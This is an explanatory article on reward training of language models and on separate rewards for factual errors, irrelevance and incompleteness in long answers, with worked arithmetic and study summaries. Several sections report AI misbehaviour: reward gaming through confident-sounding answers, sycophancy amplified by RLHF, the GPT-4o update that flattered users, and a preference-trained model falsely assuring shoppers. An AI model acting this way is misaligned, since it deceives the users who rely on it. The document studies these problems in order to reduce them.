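# Separate training rewards for factual errors, irrelevance and incompleteness in long answers

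## How reward training of language models works

Reward training is a late stage in building a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rating is a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer as a whole. Since 2023, several research groups have replaced that number with separate rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, often given sentence by sentence or claim by claim. They hope this will keep a pleasant tone from making up for a false statement. Whether it works depends a good deal on how the training turns scores into changes in the model.

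### The policy and the reward model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the prompt and everything written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws an end-of-answer marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that after "The most common gas in the atmosphere is" the model gives "nitrogen" a probability of 0.95 and "oxygen" 0.05. About one answer in twenty will then name the wrong gas, and training can make this error less common by shifting probability from "oxygen" to "nitrogen". In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy* because it determines how likely each next step is in each situation.

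Before reward training begins, the policy has already learned to write by predicting the next token across a huge body of text and then imitating example answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the policy against that reward model.

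A *reward model* is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that returns one number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data consist of choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, describes the usual procedure: take a prompt with two answers and ask human raters which of the two they prefer. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects these choices to scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

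P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training then minimizes a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer the rater chose and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the difference would be −1.5, the probability about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, and training would correct the two scores about 4.5 times as strongly. After training on many thousands of pairs, the order of the scores predicts which answers raters choose.

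The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A score of 2.0 means that raters would probably pick this answer over one that scores 0.5, not that the answer is good in any absolute sense or true. The number is an *overall preference score*, and the loss does not include the raters' reasons for their choices.

### Reinforcement learning on the score

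In each round of training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's probabilities. The size and direction of each change depend on the *advantage*, which measures how much better an answer or token did than expected. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. If the algorithm used the raw reward instead, and every answer to a prompt scored between 5 and 6, it would make all of them more likely and learn only slowly, from small differences in the size of the increases, which ones were better. Subtracting an expected score, called the baseline, removes much of the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

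A policy optimized this way may *game the reward*, which means raising its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, it might learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well whether or not they are helpful.

The usual defence is a *KL penalty*, a cost for drifting from the model's behaviour before training. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, computes its own probability for every token the policy writes. Where the policy now gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the penalty term is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, times a weight β. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, state the resulting objective compactly:

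maximize the average of: reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β at 0.1, scoring 0.2 more than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by e², or about 7.4. With β at 1, the same difference multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. A smaller β therefore makes a given difference in reward change the odds more. The values used vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, set β at 0.04, and Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for the larger of their two models. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems in 2026 still have the penalty, though many training runs that reward checkable answers to reasoning problems have dropped it.

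The penalty protects factual accuracy indirectly at best. It compares how likely the trained model and the reference model are to write a sentence, regardless of whether the sentence is true, so a false sentence that both are equally likely to write is not penalized.

The main algorithms differ in where they get the expected score. Much early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict the remaining reward from the answer up to a given token. Suppose it predicts 0.5 at the end of the first sentence and 0.1 at the end of the second. In the simplest version of the calculation, leaving the KL penalty aside, the advantages of the second sentence's tokens add up to −0.4. PPO can therefore treat parts of an answer differently even though the reward model scores only the finished text. Deciding which parts of an answer a reward should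 strengthen or weaken is called *credit assignment*, and how well PPO does it depends on the accuracy of the value model. *DeepSeekMath* describes two drawbacks of this approach. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to predict accurately at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

PPO also limits how much the model changes on each batch of answers, which limits the damage a mistaken reward can do at one time. It usually takes several update steps on a batch, and it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the answer. If the limit is 20 percent, a token that has a positive advantage and started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the updates from that batch once its probability passes 0.12.

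Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the step limit and drops the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four answers receive rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, the mean reward is 0.5. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

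| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

Answer C has a positive reward but still loses probability because it scored below the group's mean. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative way of limiting the update, explains that the sign of an answer's value shows whether the answer scored above or below that mean, and that every token of the answer receives the same value. All of A's tokens therefore get 1.4, including those in any false sentence A contains.

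Dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences in reward as much influence as large ones. Four answers with rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of 0.02 between best and worst pushes the policy as hard as the gap of 1.4 in the table. If the reward model's scores are off by about 0.01, GRPO may be amplifying noise. Lambert discusses a variant that leaves out the division, but with it the policy learns less from hard prompts where only one or two answers in the group succeed. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

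Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers. It works from a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and it exploits the exact solution above. If the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, then one can run the formula backwards and read a reward off the policy: apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward is β × ln(p/p₀), where p is the policy's probability for the answer and p₀ the reference model's. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

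loss = −ln σ(β ln(p/p₀) for the chosen answer − β ln(p/p₀) for the rejected answer).

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the chosen answer e² times more likely and the rejected answer e³ times less likely. The logarithms are then 2 and −3. With β at 0.1, their difference is scaled to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

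DPO is much simpler to run than PPO or GRPO, but the answer pairs may come from other models or from an earlier state of the policy, so the training can miss faults that the policy has picked up since. Another weakness, which Lambert describes, is that the loss rewards only a growing gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has checked. What the model learns also depends on who or what chose the preferred answers. Most preference datasets record general approval, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that ranked the answers in each pair by factual accuracy instead.

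### One number for dozens of statements

This kind of training works best when an answer is right or wrong as a whole, like the solution to an equation. A long answer to a factual question may contain thirty separate statements, a few of them false, but it gets only one overall preference score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe two problems with this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Human raters find it hard to compare two long texts reliably when each has a different mix of faults. The reward based on their choices is also sparse, because it is a single number attached to the last token and doesn't show which part of the text earned it.

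As a rough calculation, suppose each of the thirty statements independently raises or lowers the score by 0.1. For any one statement, the other twenty-nine together make the score vary by about 0.54 (0.1 times the square root of 29), more than five times that statement's own effect. A single answer therefore reveals almost nothing about the statement, and it takes roughly thirty answers for its effect to stand out from the noise. Part of the difficulty is the number of answers needed. But averaging over more answers only works if false statements lower the score, which depends on whether raters notice them and care.

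Wu and colleagues illustrate the faults with a short answer to a question asking for the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. The answer first explains that the atmosphere is a layer of gases held in place by gravity. It then correctly lists nitrogen first and oxygen second, but wrongly lists carbon dioxide third. The third most common gas in dry air is argon.

This answer has three errors, each of a different *error type*. The sentence about carbon dioxide is a **factual error**, a statement that is incorrect or unsupported by the available evidence. The opening sentence is true, but it is an **irrelevance** because it does not help answer the question. Wu and colleagues also include repetition and incoherence in this category. The absence of argon is a case of **incompleteness**, since the answer leaves out information that the question asks for.

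An edit can fix one type of problem and leave another. Deleting the last sentence removes the factual error, but the answer still names only two gases. Replacing carbon dioxide with argon fixes both the error and the omission but leaves the irrelevant opening. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. A policy that loses reward only for factual errors scores well by stopping after nitrogen, and one that gains reward only for completeness scores well by listing as many gases as it can.

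Factual errors and irrelevant statements appear at specific points in an answer, where training can assign a reward. An omission has no specific location, so a scorer has to read the whole answer and know what the question calls for to find it.

Suppose a rater compares this answer with a shorter one, "Nitrogen, oxygen, argon", and picks the longer one because it explains more. That comparison trains the reward model to score the longer answer higher, but it doesn't record that the answer won despite the error about carbon dioxide. The training that follows will therefore make the error a little more likely along with the explanation. A *dedicated signal*, a reward computed for one property only, would mark the false sentence as false regardless of the rater's opinion of the rest, so Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the three error types.

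## What an overall preference score does to factual accuracy

Before building separate rewards, a developer should check whether training on the overall preference score is making the policy less factually accurate. This can happen even if every rater dislikes false statements, because raters can only mark down the errors they notice.

Suppose raters take 2 points off an answer for each error they notice, but notice only one error in five. The average penalty for an error is then 0.4 points. If a confident tone adds 0.6 points, a confident answer with an error scores 0.2 points higher on average than a hesitant answer without one. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the confident answer by about 7.4. Raters would have to notice 30 percent of errors to cancel the effect of tone. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't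 shrink it.

A confident true answer would still score highest, 0.4 points above the confident false one. The damage is therefore greatest where the policy has not learned the fact and must either guess or hedge. In this example, a confident guess scores higher than a hedge even if the guess is always wrong.

### Which errors raters miss

The one-in-five figure is close to one measured in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which compared overall scores with judgements of specific faults. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten error types, including factual errors, irrelevance, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group gave the texts overall scores from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought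 important.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the error marks. The weight of an error type is the number of points a text is expected to lose when it has that error. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the material in the prompt had much smaller weights. Harmful content and bad grammar had no weight, but both were so rare in these texts that there was little data for estimating their weights.

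A small weight for factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them much, or that the people marking errors failed to find them. A second experiment tested how well annotators found errors. The researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the models to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The percentages below are the shares of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

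| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate divided by researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The cautious answers did contain fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer factual statements. The last column is only a rough detection rate, since the two groups may have flagged different answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. But the differences are large. If a confident tone reduces the share of errors that are noticed from 21 to 9 percent, the average penalty in the opening example falls from about 0.4 to 0.2 points, in addition to the 0.6 points that the tone adds directly.

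Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer affected what they marked as a factual error, so a separate box for factual errors is not enough to get reliable labels. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. This happened even though the instructions had asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A separate reward for factual errors trained on such labels would learn part of the bias it is supposed to remove.

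The models in this study are long outdated, and current ones make different mistakes, but the results about raters will probably stay relevant longer. The study's evidence on training itself is weaker. Assertiveness scores correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, which could mean that raters like assertive answers or that better answers also sound more assertive. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but also differed from them in other ways.

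### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing a reward makes an unwanted behaviour more common. Their main case is *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. The same mathematics applies to any other yes-or-no property of an answer, such as whether it contains a factual error.

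The derivation starts from the exact solution in the previous section: training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. For a prompt containing a false belief, divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(reward/β) among the agreeing answers and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. Multiplying and rescaling gives

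share of agreeing answers after training = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Subtracting p from both sides gives the change:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Every factor except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If 30 percent of answers agree at first, and m₁ is 2 and m₀ is 1, the share rises to 0.6/1.3, or 46 percent. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so a model that almost never goes along with a particular false belief changes little.

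When training is weak (β is large), e^(reward/β) is approximately 1 + reward/β, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The effect of strong training depends more on the highest-scoring answers in each group. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. The agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With β at 10, m₁ is 1.11 and m₀ is 1.03, so agreement rises. With β at 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 2.91, so agreement falls. A developer who compares only average rewards can therefore get the direction wrong.

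Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers to the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly and there are enough data, the gap equals the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. The type of answer with the higher average reward may not be the one raters choose more often. If the agreeing answer wins 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1 percent of the time in the tenth, it wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correcting answers slightly higher on average, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference in the other nine.

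Raters may favour agreement because they find a supportive answer more pleasant, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

Their experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and those written to be accurate scored higher on the rest.

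To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers sampled several answers from a separate model that had not yet had reward training and kept the one with the highest reward (*best-of-N*). As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and decreased on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. The main weakness is that the two sets of answers came from different instructions and may differ in length or warmth as well as in agreement, so some of the measured gap could be a reward for an encouraging style. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

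The paper's proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀.

In the example above, with β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 and the share of agreeing answers returns to 30 percent. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected policy stays closest to what uncorrected training would have produced, but they did not train a model with the correction. The correction leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It also requires a detector for agreement and a way of knowing which beliefs are false, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

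### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together reduced the weight of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

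A reward signal can lose influence when another signal is given more weight, even if the first signal doesn't change. Suppose an agreeable but false answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.8 higher on user approval. If user approval has a weight of 0.25, the false answer scores 0.1 lower in total. If the weight is 0.5, it scores 0.1 higher. Other signals can outweigh a dedicated signal for factual accuracy in the same way, so adding one guarantees little until its weight has been checked against everything else in the reward.

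The tests before launch did not stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It took user approval as evidence that there was no problem, even though approval data had helped cause the problem. OpenAI did have evaluations for hallucination, but it used them mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

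The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt by Sunday, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. It then committed to treating hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither explanation includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown.

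### Truthfulness before and after preference training

Controlled studies can separate these effects better. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after training on user satisfaction in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of product features, while the shopper could see only prices. The researchers looked at what the assistant told shoppers about whether the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

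When the product lacked the feature, the share of Llama-3-8B answers falsely claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8 percent before training to 67.9 percent after. When the table did not give the information, false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent, and the share of answers expressing uncertainty fell from 62.3 to 9.7 percent. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80 percent of answers receiving the top rating.

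The researchers also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. After training, its claims followed these estimates much less closely, while the estimates deteriorated less. The training had mainly changed what the model asserted. Giving such a model more knowledge would not fix the problem, because the training rewards the claim regardless of that knowledge.

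The shop was designed to create a conflict between honesty and pleasing the customer, and another language model simulated the raters. The effect was much smaller on two broader tests, where empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, misleading half-truths and unverified claims increased by about 4 to 10 percent, compared with 27 to 58 percent in the shop.

Results are mixed for more ordinary preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models before and after standard DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate in the table is the share of answers scoring below 5. The last column shows results for a version of DPO that also uses a true-or-false label for each answer.

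| Model | Before | Standard DPO | DPO with factuality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the error rate in five models and lowered it in two. The two that improved started with the highest rates, both above 40 percent. General preference data may help a model that makes many gross errors and hurt one that is already fairly accurate, but seven models are too few to establish this, and the smallest differences may be noise.

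Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the increases to pairs in which the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true. For a question about the capital of Australia, for example, a rater may prefer a fluent answer naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". DPO then makes the false answer more likely relative to the true one. Their method swaps the labels in such pairs and trains for a larger gap in probability whenever the preferred answer is true and the other is false. All seven models hallucinated less with this method than with standard DPO, and six hallucinated less than they had before training. The same judge model supplied the training labels and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's biases.

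### When preferences do reward accuracy

Preference training does not always reduce factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues found fewer factual errors after training on overall preferences. The effect depends a good deal on what the raters know when they choose.

The clearest comparison comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group that ran the shop experiment. The paper trained models on 10,000 comparisons in each of three advice settings, again with a language model as the rater. In one condition, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the rater first learned what happened next, for example that the television the shopper bought lacked the promised resolution. The paper scored the real benefit to the shopper as −1 for a product that failed the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met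 the requirement.

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit below zero. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised both, and the models' answers acknowledged when no product met the requirement. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, training on immediate ratings made models less accurate than before, while training on the later ratings made them more accurate. In a study with human participants, the models trained on the later ratings also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

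Raters notice a larger share of errors when they learn the outcome. If they notice every error, the average penalty in the opening arithmetic is the full 2 points, which is more than the 0.6 points gained from a confident tone. A question about history has no outcome that will expose a false answer, so raters need evidence instead.

People use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims with an AI system's help and let them open the underlying sources. Participants relied on the sources in every condition, but less often when the system also offered a written explanation. An assistant's verdict is also risky because it may be wrong exactly where people most need help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI help for raters on sentences where the assistant alone was less accurate than people, and noted that its search results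 and verified quotes might still be useful there. It seems safer to put the relevant passage next to each claim and leave the verdict to the rater.

Overall scores also depend on what raters do beforehand. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who had checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not. An overall preference score collected after a fact check therefore provides a different training signal from one collected on first impressions.

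### Auditing a dataset or a reward model

A developer can test for lost accuracy before any training. The main test is to correct one fact in an answer, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the score rises. Ordinary preference pairs don't work for this test because they compare different responses and so can't isolate a single feature, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) points out in a study of writing style. The procedure has five steps.

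1. **Check the preference pairs.** Take a few hundred pairs and compare both answers with evidence. Among the pairs where one answer is true and the other false, count how often the false one won. If 120 pairs differ in this way and the false answer won 48 of them, 40 percent of the relevant comparisons favour the error.

2. **Correct one fact.** Collect about 200 answers in which the policy made a factual error of its own. Change only the wrong detail, such as "68 percent nitrogen" to "78 percent nitrogen", and score both versions. A reward model that ignores the fact will score the corrected version higher about half the time. With 200 answers, chance alone moves that share by about 3.5 percentage points, so 60 percent would be a real but weak effect. Errors that the policy makes naturally are better test material than errors written for the purpose. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark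 for reward models, found that reward models had most difficulty when all the wrong answers were natural ones.

3. **Compare the correction with a change of tone.** Rewrite the same sentence to sound more confident without changing any fact. If correcting the error adds 0.3 to the score and the confident wording adds 0.5, the reward model will score a confident error above a hesitant truth. Any edit can shift a score, so include harmless ones as controls. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), adding a false nickname to the correct answer "Rome" lowered the score, but adding a true nickname also left it below that of the single word.

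4. **Move the error around.** Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, inserted false statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put matching true statements at the same places in a second copy. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, missed more of the errors in longer answers and in the middle of an answer. A conventional reward model that outputs a single score coped better with length, but was more accurate when the error came near the end. An audit that uses only short answers could miss both weaknesses.

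5. **Test the policy's own answers.** Generate many answers to each prompt, sort them into true and false, and compare the averages of e^(reward/β) in the two groups, using the β planned for training. Then select the highest-scoring answer out of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and check whether the error rate rises. A reward model can pass the one-fact test and still fail here if the policy's false answers tend to be longer or more confident than its true ones.

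## The original method: three error types, three reward models

Wu and colleagues trained their three reward models on errors that annotators had marked, then used all three to train a policy with PPO. They also had the same group of annotators choose between whole answers, and trained a second policy on those choices. Both policies started from the same model and were trained on the same questions, so most of the difference between them should come from the type of feedback.

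### Questions, passages and marked errors

The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two correct answers, because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that July. Every question came with Wikipedia passages, so the policy could look for the answer in the text instead of relying on memory. The resulting dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

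The starting policy was T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters. It first learned to imitate human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. It then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, chosen from about 70 who took a qualifying test, marked the errors in its answers.

A worker highlighted each faulty span of text and gave it one label, and the researchers grouped these labels into relevance errors and factual errors. A statement counted as a factual error if the passages contradicted it or if none of them confirmed it, so a true statement could count as an error if the passages did not mention it. The worker also listed the passage sentences whose information was missing from the answer, and rewrote the answer to fix all these errors.

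When text was both irrelevant and false, workers marked it only as irrelevant. Suppose an answer about the prime minister adds that Borden was born in Toronto. According to the passages, he was born in Nova Scotia, but a worker who found the remark irrelevant would not check it, so the false birthplace would not be counted as a factual error. The rule avoids penalizing the same words twice, but it makes the number of marked factual errors depend on how strictly workers judge relevance. They judged it strictly, and 76 percent of the marked errors concerned relevance while 24 percent concerned facts. Three-quarters of the answers were also incomplete.

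Relevance was defined partly by convention. Workers could see a human-written reference answer, and background information counted as relevant only if the reference also used it. This rule kept the labels consistent, but the relevance reward model had to predict them without the reference as input.

Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers. They seldom agreed on where an error began and ended. They agreed much more often on whether a sentence contained a factual error (92 percent of sentences) and whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error (83 percent). A sub-sentence is a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons. For completeness, they agreed on 85 percent of answers. The researchers therefore scored facts by sentence, relevance by sub-sentence and completeness by answer. Some of this agreement is chance. Two people who each call 75 percent of answers incomplete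 at random will agree 62.5 percent of the time, so 85 percent is only about 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Workers took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one answer. Giving preferences also took about six minutes per question, but workers compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

### The reward models

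All the reward models used Longformer-base, a model that processes long texts but does not generate them. The table includes the overall preference model that Wu and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Reward model | Unit it scores | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | 15,438 sub-sentences | 69.6% |
| Facts | Sentence | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | 6,821 pairs of answers | 70.9% |
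| Overall preference | Whole answer | 14,981 pairs of answers | 57.2% |

The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. At each separator, it estimates the probability that the next sub-sentence has an error. The training loss is −ln(probability of the correct label). The factual model works the same way on whole sentences, but its input also includes the passages. Its loss excludes sentences marked only for relevance errors, since nobody checked whether they were true.

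During policy training, both models return +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error", regardless of their confidence. A sentence with an estimated error probability of 0.51 therefore receives the same −1 as one at 0.99.

The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score and is trained on pairs of answers with the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary preference model. The researchers labeled these pairs automatically instead of having people compare them. They matched each part of the worker's corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages, to list the passage sentences that a complete answer should draw on. They then sampled four new answers from the starting policy, matched those in the same way, and treated the answer with less missing information as the better one in each pair.

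The overall preference model picks the preferred answer in 57.2 percent of pairs, only a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault. The fairest comparison is with the completeness model, which also chooses between two answers and gets 70.9 percent right. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because an automatic matching rule produced the completeness pairs, and a rule is probably easier to learn than the choices of 15 people.

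The factual model's accuracy is 77.8 percent, but a model that approved every sentence would score about 68 percent, because that share of sentences in the training data had no factual error. The factual model's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, is 67.5 percent. These accuracy and F1 figures imply that, out of 100 sentences, the model correctly flags about 23 and misjudges about 22. If errors are as common as in the training data, it misses about 9 of the 32 sentences with errors and wrongly penalizes about 13 of the 68 without.

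The researchers read 20 of these mistakes and found that the factual model often went wrong on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages instead of copying them. It did better on direct answers to the question, where accuracy matters most. Direct answers contained more than 80 percent of the factual errors that workers had marked, and the model caught over 80 percent of the errors there. The relevance model rarely penalized a direct answer but struggled to judge background information, which is unsurprising given that the reference answers determined which background was relevant.

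### The combined reward

PPO needs a reward for every token. Wu and colleagues place each reward on the last token of the text it refers to, multiply it by a weight, and subtract the usual KL penalty:

reward at token t = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β × ln(p/p₀).

Here Rₖ is the score from reward model k, and its term is zero unless one of that model's segments ends at token t. The weights wₖ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. As before, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give token t.

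Take a three-sentence answer to the question about the three most common gases in the atmosphere: "The atmosphere is a layer of gases held in place by gravity. The most common gas is nitrogen, and the second is oxygen. The third is carbon dioxide." Assume that the relevance and factual models judge every segment correctly and that the completeness model, noticing the absence of argon, returns −0.4. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

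| Last token of | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| Sentence 2, up to the comma | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| Sentence 2, second part | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Sentence 3 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

The whole answer receives a total reward of 0.98, which includes a separate factual reward of −0.5 for the sentence about carbon dioxide. Replacing carbon dioxide with argon changes that −0.5 to +0.5, and if the completeness score also rises to 0.4, the total reaches 2.22. Deleting the false sentence raises the total only to 1.18, so the policy gains far more from correcting the error, provided it can find the right gas.

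The first sentence is irrelevant but still earns 0.2, because its reward for being true exceeds its penalty for being off topic. With these weights, every true sentence adds to the total even if it does not help the reader, which rewards the policy for writing more. The factual model also has to extrapolate when it scores such a sentence, because it was not trained on sentences marked only as irrelevant.

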